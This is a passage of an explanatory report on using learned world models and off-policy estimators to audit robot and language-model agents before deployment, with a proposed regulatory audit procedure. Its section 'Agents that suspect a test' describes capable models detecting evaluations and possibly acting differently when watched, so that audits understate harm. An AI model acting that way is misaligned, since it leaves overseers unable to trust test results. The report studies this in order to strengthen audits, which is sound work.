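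Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, presented an early version of a system now called WorldGym. They trained a video model on recordings of real robots and on episodes from LIBERO, a simulator with programmed physics, and used GPT-4o as the judge. They then ran the OpenVLA policy in both LIBERO and the video model. Some of the training episodes came from OpenVLA, so they added random noise to its movements to create policies less like those in the training data.

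| Policy | Success in LIBERO | Success in the video model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, average of four task groups | 67% | 42% |
| With slight noise | 9% | 50% |
| With more noise | 6% | 28% |
| With heavy noise | 0% | 12% |

The video model underestimated the familiar policy and greatly overestimated the unfamiliar ones. Quevedo and colleagues emphasise that it ranked the three noisy policies correctly. However, it gave the slightly noisy policy a higher success rate (50%) than the original (42%). That difference could be chance, but the model did not reproduce a real gap of 58 points, with the original about seven times as successful. An auditor comparing a new agent with a familiar one needs this comparison to be right. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) similarly warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that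 reaches new states or exploits an error in the model.

### Why generated robots succeed too often

Some errors arise because a video model is trained to continue real footage, but in a rollout it has to continue its own output (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026, *Persistent Robot World Models*). Small flaws then compound, and within seconds a bowl can become a shapeless blob. To reduce these errors, Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues train the model on its own rollouts, generating several continuations and reinforcing those closest to the real footage. People preferred the new videos 80% of the time, although this does not show that success rates estimated from them would be more accurate.

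The training data also contain too few failures. Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a model may learn that an object rises whenever a gripper closes near it and lifts. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this without recording new failures. They altered the robot's recorded movements so that some grasps would miss, generated several videos for each altered movement, and scored the videos with a model trained on human labels of physical errors. They then used reinforcement learning to reduce these errors. In a test with 160 altered movements, the share of videos with an implausible interaction fell from 48% to 6%.

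They also compared success rates in the generated videos, as judged by people, with those in RoboTwin, a conventional simulator. The test covered four policies on three two-armed tasks, each at two levels of difficulty, with 240 episodes in total. The average error in the success rate was 7.08 percentage points, compared with 12.92 for a baseline model that showed too many successes.

The test covered 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty, with ten episodes each. An average error of 7.08 percentage points therefore means that the success counts were off by 17 in total, down from 31. The new model's overestimates and underestimates almost cancelled out, so its overall count was only one success too high. This is good evidence that the correction reduced false successes, but the results used as ground truth came from another simulator, and ten episodes per combination are too few to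 reliably reveal a rare failure.

### A correlation of 0.983 with real robots

In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report closer agreement, and with real robots. They trained their world model, HF-WM, on videos of people and robots, and then on altered movements in a way similar to Li and colleagues. They tested it against 540 real sessions, 90 for each of six policies, and used GPT-5 to judge the generated videos. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.983, and the average error was 2.41 percentage points.

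This is an impressive result, but the correlation is based on only six policies, and a standard approximation gives it a 95% interval of about 0.84 to 0.998. Each policy's success rate comes from only 90 sessions, so a real rate near 50% is uncertain by about 10 points either way. The simulator could also match a policy's success rate exactly while mispredicting individual sessions, for example by turning ten real failures into successes and ten real successes into failures.

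A more important limitation for an audit before deployment is that the policy never responded to the frames HF-WM generated. Robot policies choose their movements from what their cameras show. In this test, HF-WM received the first image of each session and the sequence of actions the policy had already taken on a real robot. The test therefore resembles the 2014 insulin study, in which simulated patients received real patients' recorded doses. It shows that the model can predict the results of known actions, but not that it can predict what a new policy would do over a whole episode.

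A simulator's accuracy also depends on its design. Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, changed how a video model compresses images to make the next compressed frame easier to predict. With the same training budget, this raised the correlation between simulated and real success by up to 0.45. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), which draws on more than 324,000 evaluation rollouts, found that reliability depends on the training data, the model's memory and how it represents actions.

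### The right success rate with the wrong failures

Two policies for a care robot may each fail 10% of the time but pose very different risks, for example if one fails to pick up a cup and the other drops hot tea on a patient. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether world models reproduce such differences. In the main experiment, five policies each attempted 20 RoboTwin tasks, with 50 episodes per task. The researchers also ran the same policies in seven world models, where the policies responded to the generated images.

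Two experts labelled the type of each failure and the stage at which it occurred. In a planning failure, the robot chose the wrong object, goal or order, and in an execution failure, it tried to do the right thing but did it badly. The table compares the world models with RoboTwin. Its first row shows how well a second run of RoboTwin agreed with the first run.

| Simulator | Correlation of success rates | Correlation of failure stages | Average error in frequency of failure types |
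|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, repeated | 0.942 | 0.903 | 6.1 points |
| DW05 | 0.597 | 0.052 | 15.9 points |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.260 | −0.004 | 18.4 points |
| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 0.095 | 17.1 points |
| A2World | 0.043 | −0.061 | 21.1 points |
| BWM | 0.039 | 0.045 | 23.6 points |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | −0.083 | −0.046 | 33.5 points |
| DreamDojo | −0.307 | −0.123 | 22.4 points |

DW05 was the best at comparing policies' success rates but provided almost no information about which policies failed at which stage. In a task that required arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of RoboTwin episodes and while placing a block in 16%. In DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%, so a developer who relied on DreamDojo would try to fix the robot's placing instead of its grasping.

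The correlations of success rates are also far below 0.983, but the two studies are not directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues computed the correlation across the five policies for each task, then averaged the results. Tu and colleagues pooled 90 sessions for each policy, which lets errors on individual tasks cancel. HF-WM was not among the seven models, and its policies did not have to respond to generated images.

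Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes in a scene that make a reliable policy fail. They found 60 pairs of similar scenes where a policy's success rate in RoboTwin differed by at least 30 points, then remeasured each difference with fresh random seeds. The seven world models understated the difference in 400 of 420 comparisons. Rotating a bottle by 20 degrees, for example, cut one policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

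The simulator was likely to understate the changes somewhat, because the researchers deliberately chose pairs with large changes. Even a simulator whose errors were unrelated to the scene would understate most of them. The understatement still matters for a safety audit, because the auditor is looking for sudden losses of reliability.

### Mistakes by the judge

The judge adds its own errors. In a test by Quevedo and colleagues on videos of a real robot, GPT-4o recognised about 81% of the successes. It rarely mistook a failure for a success, which helps avoid overestimating a policy. Zhang and colleagues used two newer models as judges. The models agreed on 90.1% of videos, and an expert settled the rest.

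*World-Gymnast* (2026), which uses WorldGym to test robots trained inside a world model, judges each video five times and uses the majority verdict. If each judgement were independently wrong 20% of the time, the majority would be wrong about 6% of the time, but judgements from the same model are likely to share errors.

These errors matter most when harm is rare. Suppose a robot injures someone in 0.1% of episodes, and the judge detects every injury but also flags 1% of harmless episodes. The measured injury rate would be about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. An auditor could subtract the judge's false-alarm rate, but would have to know it precisely. Measuring a 1% rate to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 150,000 videos that people have confirmed are harmless.

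It would take less work to have people review every flagged video, about 110 per 10,000 rollouts. This would remove the false alarms but would not find any injuries that the judge missed.

### Simulating a language-model agent's surroundings

A language-model agent acts by writing text, such as a search query or a command to click a button, and receives text in return. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents ADWM, a simulator for such agents. It learns from logs of other agents, with 256 to 744 episodes in each setting.

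ADWM compresses each observation into 64 numbers, and a diffusion model predicts the 64 numbers that should follow the agent's action. Another network converts the predicted numbers into inputs that the agent can process in place of words, so ADWM does not generate readable web pages. The agent then chooses its next action, and the cycle repeats. A learned component scores the episode.

The researchers tested ADWM on four benchmarks: answering questions by searching (HotpotQA), science experiments described in text (ScienceWorld), household tasks described in text (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). They made policies of different quality by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of one agent's actions with random ones. They then ran each policy in the real benchmark and compared the true ranking with ADWM's. One setting combined two agents, so it had ten policies to rank instead of five.

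| Setting | ADWM's rank correlation | 95% interval | FQE's rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.90 | 0.11 to 1.00 | −0.10 |
| HotpotQA, two agents | 0.81 | 0.23 to 1.00 | 0.12 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.82 | 0.00 to 1.00 | −0.21 |
| ALFWorld, first agent | 0.67 | −0.91 to 1.00 | 0.82 |
| ALFWorld, second agent | 0.80 | 0.11 to 1.00 | 0.00 |
| WebShop | 0.90 | 0.11 to 1.00 | 0.00 |
| **Mean** | **0.82** | | **0.10** |

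ADWM did much better than fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) on average, but the test was easy in one respect. An agent usually gets worse as more of its actions become random, and the standard form of FQE scored about 0.9 in every setting simply because its formula lowers the estimated value as randomness rises. Liu and colleagues removed this advantage from FQE before comparing it with ADWM.

According to the paper's figures, the same shortcut of ranking the versions by their share of random actions would match ADWM in two of the five single-agent settings and beat it in the other three. The results therefore provide little evidence that ADWM could rank different agents whose quality is unknown. They were also unstable. For the second ALFWorld agent, the correlation ranged from −0.50 to 1.00 across five random seeds, and the reported 0.80 comes from averaging the predictions before computing the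 correlation.

Liu and colleagues did not test calibration, and the scores do not look like success rates. The second ALFWorld agent succeeded in 25% of real episodes and scored 0.792. When all its actions were random, it never succeeded but still scored 0.778. The published procedure appears to measure how closely simulated states resemble those in successful episodes, which would explain why the scores cannot be used as probabilities.

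ADWM also steers its predictions towards observations in which the agent's later actions would be likely, which the paper describes as favouring futures in which the agent "can act effectively". In a real environment, the next web page depends on what has already happened, not on how well it would suit the agent. Steering improved the rankings on WebShop, but in a safety audit it could remove the confusing situations in which an agent is most likely to cause harm.

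Developers would struggle to detect such problems from ordinary training measures. Liu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the simulator's errors on held-out data and the accuracy of its evaluations.

### Why importance sampling fails for these agents

Importance sampling would avoid the simulator, but it weights each recorded episode by the product of the likelihood ratios for every decision. ALFWorld episodes last about 29 steps. If a new agent were 3.2 times as likely as the old one to take each of 30 recorded actions, the episode's weight would be about 10¹⁵, or about 10⁻¹⁵ if it were 3.2 times less likely. Liu and colleagues found that the likelihood ratios in their four benchmarks spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

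A rough calculation shows how much information this destroys. Suppose the logarithms of the weights follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Then

effective sample size = n × e^(−σ²)

At σ = 3, about 8,000 logged episodes provide as much information as one episode from the new agent. Ratios as extreme as those in ALFWorld suggest a σ of roughly 10, which would require more than 10⁴³ logged episodes.

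With weighted importance sampling, nearly all the weight falls on a single episode. Only about 4% to 6% of the logged ALFWorld episodes succeeded, so that episode is probably a failure, which would make the estimate zero for any agent the auditor tests. Doubly robust estimates, which add a fitted value function, did not solve the problem. One reached about 6 × 10²⁰ on a benchmark with scores between 0 and 1.

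The old agents always chose their most likely output, so the logs contain only one action for a given prompt and history, however many episodes the auditor collects. Coverage fails for any other action, and the probabilities that Liu and colleagues used for importance sampling were therefore only approximations.

The software around an agent can also change its actions. In one ALFWorld episode, the agent tried to go to the garbage can, but that command was not available at the time, so the software replaced it with the closest permitted command, which sent the agent to a cabinet. A risk estimate therefore applies to an agent together with its software, and changing either could make the estimate wrong.

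### Agents that suspect a test

All these estimates assume that the agent will behave the same way in deployment as in the simulator. A capable language model might not, because it can look for signs that it is being tested. For example, Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's safety tests, that the model sometimes said it suspected it was being tested.

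This means that an auditor cannot assume that such a model treats a test like ordinary use. It does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test, or that it would behave worse elsewhere. The policy π(a|s) depends on everything the agent can observe, including clues that the situation is artificial. If those clues are common in simulation and rare in deployment, the simulator covers different states from the ones the agent will encounter in deployment.

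Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in 2% of episodes when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 90% of simulated episodes but in no real ones, the audit would find harm in 0.1 × 2% = 0.2% of episodes, a tenth of the true rate.

Learned simulators may make it easier for an agent to detect that its environment is artificial, since a web page with broken links or a simulated person who forgets an earlier message could reveal it. Auditors can make simulations more realistic, or add and remove such clues to see whether the agent's behaviour changes. A change would be strong evidence that the simulated risk estimate is unreliable, but the lack of one would be weaker evidence of safety, because the agent might have noticed a clue that the auditor left in both versions.

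Current robot policies probably do not reason about whether they are being tested, but they can respond differently to generated images than to camera images because the generated ones contain errors that a camera would not produce.

### Screening, ranking or a risk figure?

The evidence best supports using world models to search for failures that people then investigate. If a generated video shows a robot knocking over a glass, a developer can recreate the scene safely with a real robot. A false alarm wastes some testing time. Quevedo and colleagues recommend world models as a check before real-world tests, and Liu and colleagues suggest reserving a small budget of live tests for the agents that ADWM ranks highest or cannot separate. A policy that shows no failures in a world model should still undergo live tests, because world models often miss the changes in a scene that cause failures.

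A simulator's rankings are useful when developers have already compared it with real results for similar policies and tasks. HF-WM's results support this use for robots, at least when the actions are known. For language-model agents, a convincing test would compare many different agents of similar quality, without relying on random actions to separate them.

None of these studies supports a figure for the risk of rare and serious harm. Even HF-WM's average error of 2.41 points is more than twice a harm limit of 1%, and it concerns ordinary task failure, which is much more common than injury. If a simulator reproduces only a fraction d of the harms that would really occur, then n simulated episodes without harm give an upper limit of about

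3 / (n × d)

With 10,000 episodes, the limit is 0.03% if d is 1 and 3% if d is 0.01. If the simulator cannot generate the harm, d is zero and there is no limit. An auditor would need examples of the harm to estimate d, either from real use or from experiments that reproduce it safely.

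## What should a regulator or laboratory require of such an estimate?

The main US and EU rules on medical devices, online platforms and advanced AI contain some parts of a sensible audit, such as thresholds fixed in advance and test data that developers have not seen. But they do not mention off-policy evaluation or set an accuracy standard for learned simulators. A regulator or laboratory would have to supply the rest of the audit, including a rule for when to withhold an estimate.

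### FDA guidance on simulations and AI

The closest thing to a standard for simulated evidence is the FDA's final guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), which applies only to models based on physics, physiology or other first principles. Pathmanathan (2024), an FDA scientist, explains in a presentation of the same title that the guidance excludes standalone machine-learning models. It covers only the first-principles components of a hybrid model. It would therefore cover equations like those in the diabetes simulator, but not a dynamics model trained on hospital records.

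The guidance's procedure would still be useful. The developer first states a question about the real world, which should be narrower than "Is the device safe?", and then describes what the model will contribute to the answer and how serious a wrong decision would be. The developer also sets goals for the quality of the evidence. For example, a laboratory test of a device could receive the lowest grade if it used a single sample and the highest if it used a statistically relevant number. The guidance does not specify how credible a model must be, and a developer who misses a goal may still argue that the results are adequate.

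The FDA's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) applies similar ideas to AI models that produce evidence about drugs. It rates a model's risk by how much the decision relies on the model and how harmful a wrong decision could be. For example, it gives a high-risk rating to a model used alone to decide which trial participants can go without inpatient monitoring after taking a drug with a potentially life-threatening side effect. A model that checks how much liquid is in vials of a drug gets a medium rating because the factory also measures a sample from each batch. By the same reasoning, an off-policy estimate would be high-risk evidence if it were the only reason to let an agent treat patients, and lower-risk if it only helped choose agents for a supervised trial.

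A dosing agent would probably count as a medical device itself. For such products, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), also a draft, recommends fixing the criteria for success in advance, hiding test data from the model's developers and correcting for multiple tests. It also recommends reporting results for subgroups and, where doctors make the final decision, testing doctors and software together. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency made finalising this draft a priority for the following 12 months. The final version would not be legally binding either.

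In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about how to regulate devices that use generative AI. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI*, a law firm's summary, describes a proposal for benchmark tests followed by a "clinical confirmation" that could be real or simulated. If the agency accepted simulated confirmation, it would need a way to judge learned simulators. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance.

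### European and state laws

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks, including risks to minors and to physical and mental well-being. They must do this at least once a year and before they deploy features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must consider how severe and how probable the risks are, and how their recommender systems affect those risks. Article 37 also requires a yearly independent audit, which gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The Act lets platforms choose how to estimate the risks. It would not have covered TikTok's reported experiment on US users.

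The EU's AI Act comes closer to a statistical requirement. Article 9 requires developers of high-risk systems to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which developers must declare in the instructions for use. The Act does not set the thresholds or give a number for "appropriate". An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list, which does not include an ordinary video feed, and to August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

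US state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If an agent injured patients one at a time, the harm would not meet that definition, however many patients were injured.

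### An audit in eight steps

The table sets out an audit that would fill these gaps. If the audit stops at any of steps 2 to 5, the auditor should report that the evidence does not support a numerical risk estimate.

| Step | Evidence | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the question | Written definition of the harm, its limit, the patients and the agent's version | The records cannot show the harm |
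| 2. Check coverage | Recorded treatments and importance weights | Even records without any harm could not meet the limit |
| 3. Run several estimators | Estimates for the agent, the clinicians and naive policies | An estimator fails on a known case, or the estimates fall on both sides of the limit |
| 4. Test the reward | People rescore episodes without seeing the model's scores | It misses too many confirmed harms |
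| 5. Test the dynamics model | Outcomes under policies withheld from its training | Its intervals miss too often, or the agent is less familiar than any withheld policy |
| 6. Combine the uncertainty | One range covering all the known sources of error | The upper end exceeds the limit |
| 7. Run silently | Recommendations that nobody sees or follows | The agent recommends forbidden treatments, or predictions fail on new patients |
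| 8. Release to a few people | Outcomes compared with a randomised control group | Harm crosses a boundary set in advance |

For the dosing agents, the question in step 1 might be whether a particular version would cause organ damage within 90 days in fewer than 1% of one hospital's patients. Some questions can't be answered from the logs, however large they are. Parbhoo and colleagues argue that writing down the causal question precisely shows when an estimate needs new experiments or extra assumptions, so the auditor should write it down before choosing an estimator.

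### Checking what the data could show

The auditor can check coverage before looking at any outcomes by calculating the bound as if the archive contained no harm. With 100,000 episodes, the worst-case bound calculated earlier would then be 0.065% for the cautious agent and 48% for the bold one. No result could bring the bold agent's bound below a 1% limit, so the auditor can stop before anyone sees an encouraging average and is tempted to continue. As before, the auditor must also count as harmed any patients who would receive a treatment missing from the records.

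In step 3, fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) and the simulator should reproduce the clinicians' known harm rate on patients whose records they did not learn from. Importance sampling passes this test automatically if its weights are right, because they all equal 1, so the auditor should also check how each estimator rates naive policies, as in the sepsis studies. Removing baseline prognosis from the reward, as in the stroke study, can reveal a bias that these tests miss.

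### Testing the reward and the dynamics separately

To test a learned reward, the auditor needs cases in which doctors have confirmed the harm. If the reward detects the harm in all 36 of 36 independent cases, the auditor can be 97.5% confident that it detects at least 90% of such harms, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. The cases should include unusual treatments like those the agent would give. If no such cases exist, the auditor should use a directly recorded event, such as death, instead of the learned score.

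A dynamics model should have to predict the results of policies that are not in its training data. A hospital that has never used an agent can still run this test because its doctors treat patients differently. It could train the model without the records of the doctors who treat most intensively, simulate their decisions and compare the predicted harm rate with the real one. It could then repeat the test for other groups of doctors, or for other hospitals.

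Suppose the auditor does this for 20 policies and the model gives a 95% interval for each. If the intervals are reliable and their errors independent, four or more will miss the true value only 1.6% of the time, so four misses would be a good reason to reject the model. Even if none missed, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. The test would also reveal little about the bold agent, since even the most aggressive doctors probably treat far less intensively than it would.

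To combine the results for the cautious agent, the auditor first raises the confidence level of the bound from 95% to 97.5%, which increases the bound from 0.065% to about 0.08%. Dividing by 0.9, to allow for harms that the reward misses, gives about 0.09%. The bound and the 0.9 figure each have at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the result holds with at least 95% confidence, provided the reward is as reliable for the agent's patients as for the test cases. The auditor should repeat the calculation for unrecorded factors of several strengths and publish the full range of results. An estimate based on simulation would also need an allowance for the errors found in step 5.

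### What to do without a number

A refusal to give a number need not end the project. The FDA's draft guidance on drugs lists five options for a developer whose model is not credible enough: adding other kinds of evidence, testing more rigorously or adding data, introducing controls that reduce the risk, changing the modelling approach, and narrowing or abandoning the proposed use.

One control for the bold agent would be a software limit on the number of intensive treatments per patient. With 100,000 episodes, a limit of four would raise the effective sample size from 0.8 to about 210, and a limit of three would raise it to about 570. These figures are still low because the agent would give most of its intensive treatments in the first few decisions, which clinicians rarely did. But either limit would prevent any harm that begins at the ninth treatment, even if the estimate were wrong.

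### Picking the best of 20

Even a sound estimator will overrate an agent that a developer chose for its high estimate, as in the earlier example of 100 policies compared in a dynamics model. If a developer picks the policy with the highest estimate from 20 equally good ones, and the errors in the estimates are independent and normally distributed, that estimate will be too high by about 1.87 standard errors on average.

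For example, suppose all 20 agents would harm 2% of patients and each estimate has a standard error of half a percentage point. The safest-looking agent would appear to harm about 1.1%, close to passing a 1% limit. The table shows how the problem grows with the number of candidates. The last column assumes that every candidate is just bad enough to fail and is tested independently with a 5% error rate.

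| Candidates | Average overstatement of the winner | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 standard errors | 5% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 23% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 64% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 99% |

Estimates from the same records usually share some error, which reduces the effect of selection. With a correlation of 0.75 between errors, the winner of 20 would be overstated by about 0.93 standard errors. The shared error remains, however, and may be larger. Selection also favours agents with noisy estimates, because they are more likely to look good by chance, and those tend to be the agents with the poorest coverage.

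### Fresh data and independent reruns

Choosing the agent on one set of patients and testing it once on another removes the bias that comes from picking the agent with the best score. Abdelwahed and colleagues use fresh test data in each round, which prevents a developer from tuning an agent to the test patients, but each new round still gives the developer another chance to pass by luck.

A regulator could keep the total error rate at 5% by allowing each of 20 tests an error rate of only 0.25%. The developer would then need about three times as much data to get an equally narrow margin. The regulator should also require a record of every candidate and every failed test, because the correction depends on how many there were. Retraining an agent creates a new target policy, so the old estimate no longer applies. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined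 Change Control Plan* (2025), lets developers seek agreement on planned changes in advance. Such a plan should at least require a repeat of the coverage check for each new version.

A second team should repeat the analysis from the raw records, because adding patients from the same hospital does not correct a bias that affects all its records. The team should use its own code and its own definitions of patients' states. In the sepsis studies, regrouping the same patients changed most of the learned policy's decisions.

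To rerun an estimate, an auditor needs the final dataset, the logged action probabilities, the exact agent, the software around it and the register of failed candidates. Hospitals can protect privacy by running the auditor's code on their own computers and returning only summary results. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks, and lets regulators ask how these platforms designed and tested their recommenders. Without such arrangements, a regulator may have to rely on the developer's own analysis.

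### Silent running

In silent running, the agent receives live data and makes recommendations that nobody sees or follows. This shows whether the software works with real inputs, how often the agent recommends something doctors have forbidden, and whether current patients differ from those in the hospital's records. A laboratory could do the same with a language-model agent by recording the commands it proposes without executing them.

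Silent running does not show how the agent's decisions would affect patients. Once a clinician chooses differently, the patient follows the clinician's course of treatment, and the agent's later recommendations respond to that course. The cautious agent and the clinicians would agree on 62% of decisions, so they would agree on all ten for fewer than 1% of patients. The rest of the evidence has to come from patients the agent treats.

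### A small randomised release

The first group can be very small if the main worry is a common harm. If the bold agent treated ten patients, there would be a 99% chance that at least one would suffer organ damage. If the hospital treated them one at a time and waited for each result, it could stop after the first injury. Waiting is essential when damage may take 90 days to appear, because a release that grew every week could reach thousands of patients before the first injury appeared.

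Rarer harms require larger groups. Suppose the harm never occurs under usual care, and the hospital will approve the agent only if it treats 300 patients without causing any. Passing this test would show, with 95% confidence, that the agent's risk is below 1%. But an agent with a true risk of 0.1% would fail 26% of the time. If the harm also occurs under usual care, the hospital needs a randomised control group to tell how much of it the agent caused.

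### Who bears the cost of a mistake?

A false approval mainly hurts patients or users. A false rejection costs the developer sales and also hurts patients who would have done better with the agent. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a framework "poorly calibrated, in either direction" could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device manufacturers, among others, but it is right about delay. On a platform, the company may profit from engagement while users bear the harm, so the company should not set the risk limit alone.

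The harm from each kind of mistake also determines how much evidence a regulator should demand. Suppose that wrongly approving a dangerous agent would injure 40 people before anyone noticed, while wrongly rejecting a good one would leave 10 people with injuries it would have prevented. If all injuries count equally, approval does more good than harm on average only if the chance that the agent is dangerous is below 10/(10 + 40), or 20%. If a staged release would reveal the danger after four injuries, the threshold rises to 10/(10 + 4), or about 71%. A regulator can therefore accept weaker evidence for a small release than for full deployment, although patients may reasonably demand more than a favourable average before they take part.

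### Is it fair to expose anyone to an unproven agent?

One objection to staged release is that it makes the first patients test subjects for an agent whose risk nobody could estimate. Informed consent only partly answers this objection, because a doctor cannot explain a risk that nobody knows. Some users, such as children on a video platform, may not be able to give meaningful consent.

Any new agent has first users, but a staged release limits how many there are and how long a harmful agent keeps running. It can also avoid the largest changes in treatment. A hospital could start with the cautious agent and then raise the rate of intensive treatment from 30% to 40%, 50% and so on, rather than switching directly to the bold agent. Each stage would produce records for evaluating the next, with an effective sample size of at least 63% of the actual number of patients.

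Suppose, as before, that nine or ten intensive treatments always cause organ damage. An agent that chooses intensive treatment 40% of the time would injure about 0.17% of its patients, or about eight in 5,000. Reweighting those patients' records would, on average, give the correct injury rate for the next stage, 1.1%. A hospital with a 1% limit would therefore stop before that stage, well short of the bold agent's 38% injury rate. About eight people would still have been injured, so the hospital would need a good reason to expect that more intensive treatment helps.

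This reply is much weaker when a single failure could hurt many people, or when the harm is too rare or too slow to show up in a small group. The AI Act allows real-world tests of certain high-risk systems only if people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's decisions. A doctor can ignore a recommended dose, but nobody can reverse a dose once a pump has delivered it. A hospital testing an agent meant to act alone should therefore begin with a version that needs a doctor's approval for each dose, and treat the results as evidence about the doctor and the software together.
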